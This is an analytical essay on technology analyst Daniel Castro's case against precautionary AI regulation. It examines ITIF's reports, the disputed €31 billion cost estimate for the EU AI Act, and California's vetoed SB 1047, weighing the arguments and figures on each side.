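# Daniel Castro's case against precautionary AI regulation

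## Who Daniel Castro is and why he rejects the precautionary principle

Daniel Castro is a technology policy analyst and the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, D.C. Since at least 2019, he has argued that governments should not restrict artificial intelligence (AI) to prevent harms that nobody has yet observed. He thinks they should instead enforce existing laws and write narrow new rules for specific problems that have already appeared. He opposes the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental and health regulation that favors protective action while a technology's risks are still uncertain.

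Castro worked in computer security before he turned to AI policy. According to *Daniel Castro*, his biography on ITIF's website, he studied foreign service at Georgetown University and information security at Carnegie Mellon, built training simulations at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh, and then audited federal agencies' computer systems for the Government Accountability Office. He joined ITIF in 2007, became vice president, and succeeded its founder, Robert Atkinson, on May 4, 2026, as ITIF announced that day. He also founded and still directs the Center for Data Innovation, the ITIF branch that publishes much of his writing on AI.

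The think tank ITIF lists among its first principles the beliefs that innovation is "almost always a force for good" and that economic policy exists to raise income per head. It also wants public money for research and worker training, and takes credit for part of the CHIPS and Science Act, so it is not libertarian. Castro's recent writing reflects the same outlook. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), he contrasted lawmakers who want to constrain the pace of AI development with those who want to speed its adoption.

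### Who pays for ITIF

ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. The list also includes drug makers, telecom companies, retailers and a few family foundations. It doesn't give amounts, so a reader cannot tell how much of ITIF's budget comes from companies that sell AI.

*Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021), an opinion piece on the technology news site The Next Web, pointed to ITIF board members who worked in government affairs and public policy at Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Facebook, and suggested discounting the Center's warnings about European AI rules for that reason. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, allows that a think tank may sincerely believe its own analysis. It argues that companies fund the think tank because that analysis will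 mostly support them, and that the money makes one side of the debate louder.

ITIF called the suggestion "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without the companies' support. That may well be true, but it doesn't rebut SOMO's charge, which is that the companies chose to support a group that already agreed with them. Either way, the funding doesn't determine whether a given argument of Castro's is sound, but it is a good reason to check his numbers and his choice of examples.

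### The 2019 report

Castro makes his fullest case in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report he wrote with Michael McLaughlin. They take the precautionary principle to mean that anyone proposing a technology that might harm the public or the environment must prove it will not, and that governments should limit its use until this is proven. They favor the "innovation principle," the view that most innovations benefit society and carry modest, reversible risks. Under this principle, government should clear the way for innovations and regulate case by case, where there is reason to expect that markets, tort law (private suits for compensation) and existing rules will not suffice, and where the potential harm is more than minor.

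This is a strong form of precaution. Under the best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage threatens. It does not require innovators to prove anything. Someone with that weaker view could accept most of the innovation principle, since "potential harm" and "reason to expect" also involve forecasts. In their key takeaways, however, Castro and McLaughlin say more bluntly that policymakers should wait and craft solutions for specific problems "if they occur." This does not quite match the innovation principle, which would sometimes let a regulator act before anyone gets hurt.

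Castro and McLaughlin collect eleven policies, some enacted and some only proposed, and sort them by severity. Some are bans, such as the 50-year ban on self-driving cars that a taxi-industry group urged New York to adopt in 2017 for fear of lost jobs. Others require prior approval, which the authors call "Mother may I?" regulation. Their leading example is the National Algorithms Safety Board, which Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed in 2017 to audit, monitor and license "major" algorithms. The remaining policies allow a technology, but under conditions they consider unnecessary. For instance, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written consent before it captures a fingerprint or face scan and to destroy the data once it has served its purpose. The act also lets individuals sue over violations.

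The label fits some of these policies better than others. A licensing board does put the burden of proof on the innovator, but the Illinois law doesn't require anyone to prove a product safe, and the taxi lobby was protecting incomes. The eleven policies are alike in that the authors think each one's harms outweigh its benefits. The authors say they object to unnecessary barriers, not to regulation itself, and they call safety rules for autonomous vehicles completely legitimate.

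They count ten harms from the precautionary principle, though several are versions of the same loss. The first are cost and delay. New York required companies to pay for state police to supervise their autonomous-vehicle tests, and very little testing took place there. A machine-learning system that changes often might need a new approval after each change, and start-ups are less able than established firms to pay for the proof required. The result is less innovation and slower development.

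Rules can also make AI products less effective. Researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained a system called Deep Patient on the records of 700,000 patients. It predicts diseases such as schizophrenia well, but its developers struggle to explain why it flags a particular person. A law that allowed only explainable systems would prohibit it.

Reduced adoption accounts for six of the ten harms. If people can demand human review of every significant automated decision, as European data protection law allows, a firm loses much of the speed that automation offers. Castro and McLaughlin cite a test of contract-checking software from the firm LawGeex. Twenty lawyers took 92 minutes on average to review five non-disclosure agreements, with 85 percent accuracy, while the software took 26 seconds and reached 94 percent. They argue that slower adoption leads to slower growth, higher prices,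 fewer choices, worse service and lost social benefits, such as faster searches for trafficking victims. Their last harm is lost competitiveness, which for the United States means losing ground to China in military and commercial technology.

Most of the evidence here consists of examples. Biometric laws in Illinois and Texas did lead Google to block an app there that matched users' faces to famous paintings, so the effect on consumers is real, if small. The large sums are forecasts, such as the $7 trillion "passenger economy" that Intel and a research firm projected for self-driving vehicles by 2050. Castro and McLaughlin never weigh the losses against the harms that the rules might prevent, which they would need to do to show net damage.

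### Liability for the operator

They propose algorithmic accountability in place of precaution. The operator, the party that deploys a system, must have controls to verify that the system works as intended, and must find and correct harmful outcomes. A regulator would ask whether consumers were injured, whether the operator's controls were adequate, and whether the operator corrected the harm. Penalties would rise with the operator's negligence and the severity of the harm.

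The scheme holds operators liable, not developers. Castro and McLaughlin reason that operators choose how to use an algorithm and that existing law already applies to them. An employer, for example, may not discriminate in hiring, whether a manager or a program picks the candidates. When police use facial recognition, the department is the operator. It can test whether accuracy differs by race or sex, and it decides how confident a match must be before officers act on it. Amazon recommended a 99 percent threshold to police using its product, but an officer could set a different one.

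This works best where operators understand what they are buying. A small bank that licenses a scoring model may lack the training data and staff to find its faults. The developer could fix a fault for every client at once, but under this scheme it isn't liable if it leaves the fault in place.

### From principles to a loan application

Four years later, Castro turned the argument into advice for legislators in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (Castro, 2023). The paper starts from the principle that the law should allow and forbid the same things for AI systems as for people. For example, a building that may post a guard to check identities should also be allowed to use software to do it. By the same reasoning, he and McLaughlin had argued in 2019 that self-driving cars should only have to drive better than humans, since requiring perfection would amount to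 a ban.

He also wants regulators to set performance standards and let firms decide how to meet them. Rules should be specific to each sector, he argues, because the same technique carries different risks in a car and in a stock-trading program. Before writing new laws, governments should apply existing ones on discrimination, product liability and worker safety, which bind firms whether or not they use AI. The benefits of any new rule should exceed its costs, and Castro includes in those costs the products that never reach the market. He accuses the European Commission of dismissing this loss in its AI Act.

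Lending is a good example of what these principles change. Suppose a bank wants to replace its scorecard with a machine-learning model that estimates each applicant's risk of default.

Under a prior-approval rule, the bank takes the model to a board and waits. Shneiderman gave a bank about to change how it assigns credit as an example of who should come before his board. If the reviewers catch an error, no applicant suffers from it. But the bank pays for the delay and may have to come back whenever it retrains the model. Meanwhile, the bank keeps judging applicants by the old scorecard, which may be worse.

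A rule on training data would instead require the bank to train the model on a diverse dataset, which it can start doing immediately. But the bank can comply fully and still misjudge one group of applicants, while a competitor whose model is more accurate breaks the law because its dataset is narrower.

Castro would rather require lenders to validate their models' accuracy across all protected classes, the groups that discrimination law covers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 past borrowers in group A and 1,000 in group B the same 10 percent risk of default. If 100 borrowers in group A defaulted but only 60 in group B did, the model overstated group B's risk by two thirds. A bank that refuses anyone above 8 percent would then turn away people whose real risk was 6 percent. The required validation would reveal this error whatever data or technique the model used, and the bank could fix it however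 it liked.

Accuracy is harder to measure than this suggests. A bank sees repayment only from people it lent to, so it knows least about those it refused. Accuracy can also be measured in more than one way. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that when groups default at different rates, a score that means the same risk in every group cannot also have equal averages across groups for both good borrowers and bad ones, unless it predicts perfectly. Somebody has to choose between these standards, and Castro leaves the choice open. Even so, of the three rules, his looks best for this case. A bank can test the model on past loans before using it to score new applicants, so regulating performance doesn't require waiting until someone is harmed.

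A year later, Castro and Hodan Omaar, a colleague at the Center, tried to settle which worries about AI call for a law at all. In *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (Omaar and Castro, 2024), they assigned each of 28 common concerns a type of response.

| Response | Number of concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation specific to AI | 4 | Government surveillance: federal guidelines for police use |
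| General regulation | 6 | Inferences about private traits: a national privacy law |
| AI-specific measures short of regulation | 8 | Discrimination: disclosure tools and better data |
| General measures short of regulation | 5 | Displaced workers: retraining and help finding jobs |
| No new policy | 5 | Unhealthy attachment to AI companions: too little evidence |

Omaar and Castro thus recommend regulation of some kind for ten of the 28 concerns, but rules aimed at AI for only four. They want new AI products for law enforcement to be reviewed before deployment, to check that they respect constitutional protections for speech and against unreasonable searches. This is a form of prior approval, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 report. They also want regulators to consider barring government from using AI for some high-stakes decisions, where evidence shows that it leaves people significantly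 worse off. They reason that market forces are weak in the public sector and that the harm from an error falls mostly on the person judged. Castro is evidently more willing to accept precaution when the government is using the AI.

### Ordinary harms

Penalties after the fact do little for someone who has already been harmed and cannot get redress. Castro answers that tort law and existing statutes offer compensation, that algorithmic accountability obliges operators to correct harmful outcomes, and that private firms have their own reasons to avoid mistakes. A bank, for example, loses money when it makes a bad loan and when it refuses a good one.

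Omaar and Castro themselves give some of the best reasons for doubt. A loan officer who makes mistakes affects a handful of applications a week, while a flawed algorithm can misjudge hundreds across a branch. If several banks adopt the same model, their decisions can become less accurate overall than those of human evaluators, even though the model is more accurate than the humans at any single bank. An applicant whom the model misjudges will get the same result at every bank that uses it. Since each bank acted sensibly in adopting the model, it is hard to see whom operator liability would punish.

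Much also depends on what counts as harm. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court allowed a mother to sue the Six Flags amusement park over a scan of her son's thumbprint, without showing any injury beyond the breach of the state's biometric law. Castro and McLaughlin thought the park should face little penalty, if any, because nothing bad had come of the scan. Illinois legislators wrote in the act that biometrics needed regulation because people can replace a compromised Social Security number but not a fingerprint. If they are right, the risk is irreversible, whereas the innovation principle assumes that risks are reversible. Castro and McLaughlin have a stronger case on the separate question of whether damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation are proportionate.

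The case against explainability rules depends on the empirical claim that systems people can understand are often less accurate. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputed this claim in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the same year. She argued that for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past convictions, models simple enough for people to read usually do about as well as opaque ones. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to predict reoffending. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules based on age, sex and prior offenses predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did.

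Castro and McLaughlin had considered a different counterexample, a DeepMind system that reads eye scans and shows doctors the signs of disease it has found. They replied that what one of the world's leading AI companies achieved in nearly two years does not show what other firms can do. That reply does not answer Rudin's example, a model that fits in a few lines. Their objections to a blanket mandate are stronger. It would also cover medical images and other data that simple rules handle badly, and human decisions face no such standard. Patients often do not know why a doctor referred them to a particular physician, and a firm that refuses a loan has to tell the applicant what it based the decision on but not how it reasoned. But the trade-off seems weakest in credit and criminal justice, where people most want reasons, and Castro and McLaughlin grant that explainability can be useful in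 the courts.

Castro argues that existing law can reach opaque systems because fair-lending rules bind a lender however it assesses risk. In 2023 he pointed to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had both announced efforts to apply their existing powers to algorithms. He is formally right, but discrimination can be hard to detect, because an applicant sees one refusal and a pattern may show only across thousands. A California bill that stalled in 2025, AB 1018, was meant to address this problem. Samantha Gordon of the advocacy group TechEquity, interviewed for SOMO's *The United States*, explained that it would have required developers to test decision systems for discrimination and those using the systems to disclose that they were doing so. Castro's approach also depends on enforcement, which can shrink. According to a 2025 count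 by the consumer group Public Citizen, cited by SOMO, the Trump administration had halted or withdrawn a third of investigations into alleged misconduct by large technology companies, though these were not lending cases.

Omaar and Castro consider new legal powers against algorithmic discrimination unnecessary for now, and they call compulsory audits of all high-risk systems impractical while the auditing field is immature. They prefer to support standard disclosures about models and train regulators in AI. Disclosures would help a small bank that cannot inspect the model it licenses, but they would do less for a refused applicant unless somebody has a duty to look for patterns of discrimination. Castro's 2023 accuracy rule would create that duty, so it is odd that a year later he and Omaar listed discrimination among the problems that call for measures short of regulation.

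### The nuclear exception

Castro's preference for correcting harms over preventing them depends on having a chance to correct them. A wrongly refused loan is a serious matter for the applicant, but a court can order compensation and a regulator can tighten the rules for later applications. He and McLaughlin accept that some technologies do not allow this. They write that the precautionary principle for nuclear power "makes sense, because the risk of getting it wrong can be catastrophic."

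They offer no test for deciding which other technologies belong in that class. In 2019 they kept AI out of it by dismissing Elon Musk's warnings about the end of civilization as "nonsense," and Castro was still arguing against talk of extinction in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026). His case against precaution therefore depends on AI's risks, because his own exception shifts the burden of proof back to developers if AI's worst failures could be catastrophic in the way a nuclear accident can be.

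## The EU AI Act and the disputed €31 billion estimate

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Act that applied precaution to only some uses of AI. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and leave most software almost untouched. The heavier duties would fall on high-risk systems. These included AI used as a safety component in products such as cars, lifts and medical devices, and AI that performed certain tasks in areas including education, hiring, credit, policing and border control.

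The developer of a high-risk system would have to train it on complete, representative and error-free data, document how it worked, make it log its operation, let people oversee it, and ensure that it was accurate and secure. The developer would also need written procedures for designing, testing and correcting products (a quality management system), and would have to assess whether the system met these requirements before selling it. ITIF's summary of the proposal also lists duties to register the system in an EU database and to monitor it once it was on the market. The proposal was milder than the licensing board that Castro and McLaughlin had criticized in 2019, because developers could carry out the assessment themselves for most high-risk uses, but it still required proof before any harm had occurred.

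Benjamin Mueller, then a senior policy analyst at Castro's Center for Data Innovation, wrote the best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost. In July 2021, his *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. His press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that a small or mid-sized firm deploying a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. For a firm with €10 million in turnover, that would be about 40 percent of profits.

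### How the estimate adds up

Most of the inputs come from research the Commission paid for. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) calculated the compliance cost for a typical AI system that takes €170,000 to develop. They estimated that the requirements would create about 343 hours of work, which at €32 an hour comes to €10,977. They added €12,800 a year for a part-time supervisor, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for extra data. The total is €29,277, or 17 percent of the development cost.

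They also adopted a market forecast in which EU spending on AI would grow from €15.5 billion in 2021 to €66.3 billion in 2025. The five years sum to €182 billion, and 17 percent of that is €31 billion. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the research, inferred in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had done this multiplication, though it was defending its own work. The match is close but not exact, since the Center put the 2025 cost at €10.9 billion and the study's table gives €11.4 billion.

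| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| EU spending on AI, 2021–2025 | €182 billion | Renda and colleagues, higher of two forecasts |
| Compliance cost | 17 percent of spending | Renda and colleagues |
| Share of AI that bears this cost | 100 percent | Renda and colleagues' upper bound, which the Center chose |
| New quality management system and approval of one product | up to €330,050 | Renda and colleagues, for a firm of 100 people |
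| Upkeep | €71,400 a year | Renda and colleagues, for the same firm |
| Small firm's profit | about €1 million on €10 million turnover | The Center, implied by its 40 percent figure |

None of these inputs is strictly the Commission's own, although Mueller credited his starting point to the Commission's impact assessment. The Commission wrote that assessment separately from the study and used the study's figures selectively. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson considered it critical to distinguish the two, and thought the Center had missed the distinction.

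Mueller attributed the fall of almost 20 percent in investment to the deterrent effect of compliance costs. The figure probably derives from the same 17 percent. A 17 percent cost cuts development by that much only if firms have fixed AI budgets and take every euro they spend on compliance from development. Renda and colleagues assumed instead that developers would pass much of the cost on to their customers. The 20 percent fall is also hard to reconcile with the €31 billion estimate, because if investment fell by a fifth, firms would have fewer systems to bring into compliance and the bill would be about €25 billion.

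The €400,000 figure comes from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips. He described a 100-employee company that launches a medical device without having a quality management system. Its first-year costs could reach €401,450. CEPS complained that the Center had "probably simply added" the set-up and maintenance figures, but Renda and colleagues give the same sum in their own study.

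### How much AI is high-risk

The Commission's main objection was that Mueller had applied the cost of high-risk duties to all AI. An official told Tech Monitor that he should have multiplied the percentage by investment in high-risk applications alone. Renda and colleagues had assumed that 10 percent of systems would be high-risk, and the Commission expected 5 to 15 percent. The objection is correct, and it invalidates the €31 billion as a forecast of the proposal's cost. The Center's own press release describes the duties as falling on high-risk systems.

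Mueller replied that the 10 percent was arbitrary. By his count, the sectors in which the Act recognized high-risk uses made up 35 percent of the European economy, and regulators could lengthen the list later. He had a point about the 10 percent, since Renda and colleagues themselves called the true share unknown. But his 35 percent counts whole sectors, while the proposal, as CEPS pointed out, covered only particular applications within them. In education, it covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, so timetabling software would not be covered. Even if 35 percent of AI spending were high-risk, the total would be €11 billion.

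Later evidence suggests that the Commission guessed too low. Andreas Liebl and Till Klein surveyed start-ups for a group of European AI associations, and about a third expected to fall into the high-risk class, though founders may have misread the draft law. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the appliedAI Institute in Munich classified 106 systems that companies might use. It judged 18 percent to be high-risk and 42 percent not, and could not settle the other 40 percent. The 106 systems are not a random sample of European AI, but the unclear cases support Mueller's complaint that the definitions were vague. A firm whose system is hard to classify has to pay for legal advice even if it turns out to have no further duties.

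### What firms already do

The other dispute is over how much of the required work firms would do anyway. In its impact assessment, the European Commission split the €29,277 into €2,763 for data, €4,390 for documentation, €3,627 for information to users, €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, and €7,764 for human oversight. It excluded accuracy and robustness from the developer's costs because any competent firm has to make its product work, and human oversight because whoever uses the system bears that cost. This left about €10,800. The Commission then subtracted a third for other work that firms would do regardless, leaving €6,000 to €7,000 per system, which it described as roughly 4 to 5 percent of development cost.

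Part of that reduction only changes who pays. A hospital that assigns staff to oversee a diagnostic system bears a real cost, and a total for the European economy ought to include it. The allowance for existing practice is also weak, because Renda and colleagues estimated it without observing what firms were doing. They ranked industries by how intensively they used data, then assumed that the top industry would save half its compliance costs and that the rest would gradually catch up. Most of the experts at the team's workshop also thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. At twice that wage, the full cost per system would rise from 17 to 31 percent.

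When the Commission argued that firms already ensure accuracy, Mueller told Tech Monitor that "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place." That doesn't follow, because a rule can cost careful firms little and still change the behavior of the careless firms it is meant for. But he is right that the Commission cannot claim large benefits from changing firms' behavior while treating nearly everything the law requires as routine.

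Mueller's argument about quality management systems is stronger. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, a press extract, Commission staff said they had left out the cost of setting one up because most companies making AI systems already had one. That is plausible for makers of lifts or medical devices, which product-safety law already covers. But the proposal required one from every developer of a high-risk system, including a start-up selling software that ranks job applicants. In *More Than Meets The AI*, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued that the Commission had counted costs to existing businesses but overlooked the new businesses that AI was supposed to create. Renda and colleagues had reported a similar problem in medical technology, where new EU rules forced many software-only companies to certify a quality management system for the first time.

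But €400,000 is too high an estimate for that start-up. Mueller applied Cobbaert's figure for 100 employees to a small business, which the EU defines as having fewer than 50. For a firm of 50 that starts from nothing, Renda and colleagues estimated €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. Those sums include outside audits, which the proposal did not require for hiring software. Without the audits, a recalculation from their cost table gives about €156,000 to €231,000, or 16 to 23 percent of the profits Mueller assumed. That is still a serious burden, and far more than the €6,000 to €7,000 the Commission compared with the average small firm's value added of €174,000 a year.

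The press release also described a firm that "deploys" a high-risk system, but the duty to set up a quality management system fell on developers. A shop that bought hiring software would not need one. The European Commission estimated that such users would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight, where the use required it.

### The total under other assumptions

The totals below are recalculations that all use €182 billion of AI spending and change only the share of AI covered and the cost per system. "Existing practice" means the discount Renda and colleagues applied for work firms already do.

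| Share of AI covered | Compliance cost | Total, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent (Mueller's estimate) | 17 percent | €31 billion |
| 35 percent (Mueller's defense) | 17 percent | €11 billion |
| 18 percent (clear cases in the Munich sample) | 17 percent | €5.6 billion |
| 10 percent (CEPS) | 17 percent | €3.1 billion |
| 10 percent (CEPS) | 17 percent, less existing practice | €2.4 billion |
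| 5 to 15 percent (Commission) | 4 to 5 percent | €0.4 to €1.4 billion |

Under Renda and colleagues' assumptions, formal assessments of whether systems comply would add about €2 billion to CEPS's lower figure. Mueller's total is roughly seven times what CEPS's own assumptions support if the assessments are included, and thirteen times if they are not. None of the rows includes new quality management systems, because nobody knows how many firms would need one.

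The method has a deeper problem, which affects both sides. The 17 percent is a share of what a system costs to develop, but Renda and colleagues multiplied it by forecasts of the whole AI market. A company that sells one program to a hundred customers documents it only once. Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, in *The AI Act*, tested the effect on a model firm with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue. The study's method gave a cost of nearly €4 million. When they counted the software and working hours the firm would actually need, they got €301,200, or 1.3 percent of revenue. Their model is also untested, but it suggests that a cost in the hundreds of thousands of euros is realistic for a single firm and that totals that scale with the market are unrealistic.

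### Castro's objections

Castro's criticism of the Act in his 2023 paper on regulatory principles does not depend on the €31 billion estimate. Relying on Barczentewicz and Mueller, he objected first to the original draft's definition of AI, which was so broad that it would probably have covered Microsoft Excel. The draft counted software as AI if its developers had used machine learning, logic-based or statistical methods and it produced outputs for objectives that people had set.

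Barczentewicz and Mueller imagined a school that writes a spreadsheet macro to check whether applicants live in its catchment area. The macro applies logic and helps decide admissions, so the school would have to meet the high-risk duties. This is a good example of a rule covering software its drafters cannot have had in mind. Their example of a bank's tool that helps call-center staff find customer files is weaker, because the draft covered the assessment of people's creditworthiness, not banking software in general.

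Castro argued that the Commission had neglected indirect costs, such as lost productivity and products that never reach the market. He wrote that these can exceed the cost of compliance. Mueller's €31 billion estimate does not include them. When reporters asked about costs, a Commission spokesperson answered that the law would increase trust in AI and therefore demand for it. Castro thought there was "virtually no evidence" for this.

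The impact assessment contains a little evidence that a lack of rules holds AI back. IBM stopped selling facial recognition in 2020 after claims that such systems discriminated, and hospitals were slow to adopt AI for reading COVID scans because nobody had certified it. These are anecdotes, but so is much of Castro's evidence that rules hold AI back. Neither he nor the Commission measured the effect of rules on adoption, which could be positive or negative and could be larger than all the compliance costs.

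His most interesting objection is about hiring. The Commission had considered that its rules might keep some recruitment software off the market, and concluded that the right to non-discrimination "prevails over the loss of economic activity." Castro replied that the software might itself reduce discrimination by judging candidates more objectively than managers do. If so, the Commission was wrong to treat this as a choice between rights and money, because blocking the software would leave applicants to be judged by more biased managers.

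However, someone has to find out whether a given tool is fair. The impact assessment cites Amazon's decision to scrap a recruiting tool that showed bias against women. The Act would not have banned recruitment software, and its requirements on data and accuracy would have produced some of the evidence a buyer needs to tell a fair tool from a biased one. Castro himself proposes that lenders validate their models across protected groups, which requires similar evidence. His objection therefore applies mainly to the paperwork and fixed costs that might deter a small developer with a good product, and much less to the testing.

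### From the proposal to the postponement

Before adopting the Act in 2024, legislators narrowed its definition of AI to systems that infer how to produce their outputs. They explained that it should not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so the school's macro would no longer count. They also exempted systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory tasks in high-risk areas, unless the systems profile individuals. Castro and his colleagues were right that the original definition was too broad, and the final text largely fixed this.

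Other changes added costs. The final Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and requires public bodies, banks and insurers to assess how some high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before using them. Mueller's calculation, whatever its merits in 2021, therefore does not apply to the law the EU adopted.

The law also did not arrive when he expected. The Act (Regulation 2024/1689 of June 13, 2024) entered into force on August 1, 2024, and most of its provisions were due to apply two years later. The high-risk duties were to start in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system, as the European Commission explained in 2025 when it proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amendments had postponed these dates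 to December 2, 2027, and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2, 2028.

Mueller's five years ended before firms had to meet any of the high-risk obligations, so his forecast remains untested. He was estimating what the rules would cost once they applied, so the absence of those costs by 2025 doesn't refute the forecast. The postponement doesn't confirm it either, because legislators can find a law burdensome or badly prepared even if it wouldn't cost €31 billion.

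The delay weakens the Commission's low estimate somewhat. A major reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to show firms how to comply were not ready. In 2021 the Commission had expected such standards to reduce the cost of audits and to let some developers check their own systems instead of paying an outside body. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance warned in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that enforcing the Act without proper preparation would harm the small firms it represents. Barczentewicz and Mueller had argued in 2021 that it was too early to design detailed rules, and compared the attempt to writing full engine standards and driver-certification rules in 1910. The missing standards support that argument more than they support any number in the Center's estimate.

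### Evidence on actual costs

Nobody can yet measure the cost of complying with the high-risk duties because they do not yet apply, although firms have begun to prepare. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups, and found significant practical hurdles even before the main provisions took effect. Interviews of this kind cannot establish the total cost of compliance.

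The industry's figures are still estimates. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association then arguing for a delay, estimated that a company of 50 people would pay €320,000 to €600,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year after that. The headline repeated the €31 billion figure almost five years after CEPS had explained what was wrong with it.

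ACT, an association of app developers, surveyed small technology firms and reported that nearly 60 percent of developers in the EU and the United Kingdom had delayed launches because of regulation. More than a third had removed or downgraded features. These are the kinds of indirect costs that Castro accused the Commission of ignoring, but the survey cannot show that the AI Act's high-risk duties caused them, because those duties had not begun and the United Kingdom is not in the EU.

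The nearest comparison based on actual spending is the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. A 2019 survey cited in the European Commission's impact assessment found that 40 percent of small and mid-sized firms spent more than €10,000 on GDPR compliance in the first year, and 16 percent spent more than €50,000. The two laws impose different requirements, and the GDPR figures are per firm, while the Commission's €6,000 to €7,000 estimate for the AI Act is per AI system. Still, the survey gives reason to doubt that a small developer complying with the AI Act for the first time will spend as little as the Commission estimates.

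## California's SB 1047 and the call for a single federal rulebook

California's SB 1047 had a much narrower target than the EU's high-risk rules, which would reach small firms that sell hiring software. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. He wanted the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to guard against catastrophic threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure.

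The Center for Data Innovation opposed the bill the same month. Omaar explained in *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* that a developer could comply in two ways. It could certify before training began that the model would not have hazardous capabilities, for example because it would perform worse than models already considered safe. Otherwise, it would have to take on nine duties. These included being able to promptly shut down the model and all its copies and derivatives, and following all "covered guidance," which included federal and state guidance, other bodies' standards and industry best practices.

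Omaar considered the certificate unworkable because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. She added that developers would sign it under penalty of perjury and could seemingly face a felony charge if someone later misused a model in a way they had not foreseen. She was right about forecasting, but perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not qualify. She also objected to making data centers monitor customers who might be training such models, and warned that developers would leave California.

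### What the amendments removed

Legislators rewrote much of the bill over the next six months. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the certificate in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Communications of the ACM's *California’s AI Act Vetoed* reports that later changes dropped a criminal penalty and required "reasonable care" from developers instead of "reasonable assurance."

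| Omaar's objection in February 2024 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Developers must certify a model's safety before training it | Removed, though a written safety plan was still due before training |
| A false certificate is perjury | Removed |
| The bill covers models of "similar general capability," which it does not define | Replaced by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs |
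| Developers must be able to shut down every copy and derivative | Narrowed to those the developer controls |
| Developers must follow all covered guidance | Gone from the committee's list of duties by June |
| Data centers must check customers and be able to cut off training | Kept |
| A single state is regulating a national industry | Kept |

The amendments therefore met most of her objections to the drafting. The safety plan had to name the tests a developer would run and the conditions for a shutdown, and a developer can specify both without knowing how the model will turn out. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, remained a problem. Their developers no longer needed a way to switch off other people's copies, but they still had to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic uses of modified versions, which is hard to do once the model is on someone else's computer.

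By this stage the bill also did not closely match the precautionary principle as Castro defines it. No agency had to approve a model. Developers would judge for themselves whether releasing it carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and outside auditors would check their compliance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the attorney general could seek damages or a shutdown only after harm had occurred or when public safety was in imminent danger. But Castro objected to the duties the bill still placed on developers before any harm occurred.

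### Two reasons for a veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In a statement from ITIF, Castro called the veto the right decision. He said that the proposed safety measures "lacked an evidence-based foundation" and seemed disconnected from the debate among AI safety researchers. He preferred the laws on deepfakes and digital likenesses that Newsom had signed earlier that month, because they addressed specific problems without regulating the underlying technology.

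Although Newsom vetoed the bill, as Castro wanted, he rejected much of Castro's reasoning. Like Castro, he wanted regulation based on evidence and worried about the state's AI industry. But he complained that the bill picked out models by their size, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This is an argument for regulating more models, or for regulating them by how people use them. Communications of the ACM reports that he agreed with the bill's sponsors that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. He also suggested that a "California-only approach may well be warranted," which Castro called misguided.

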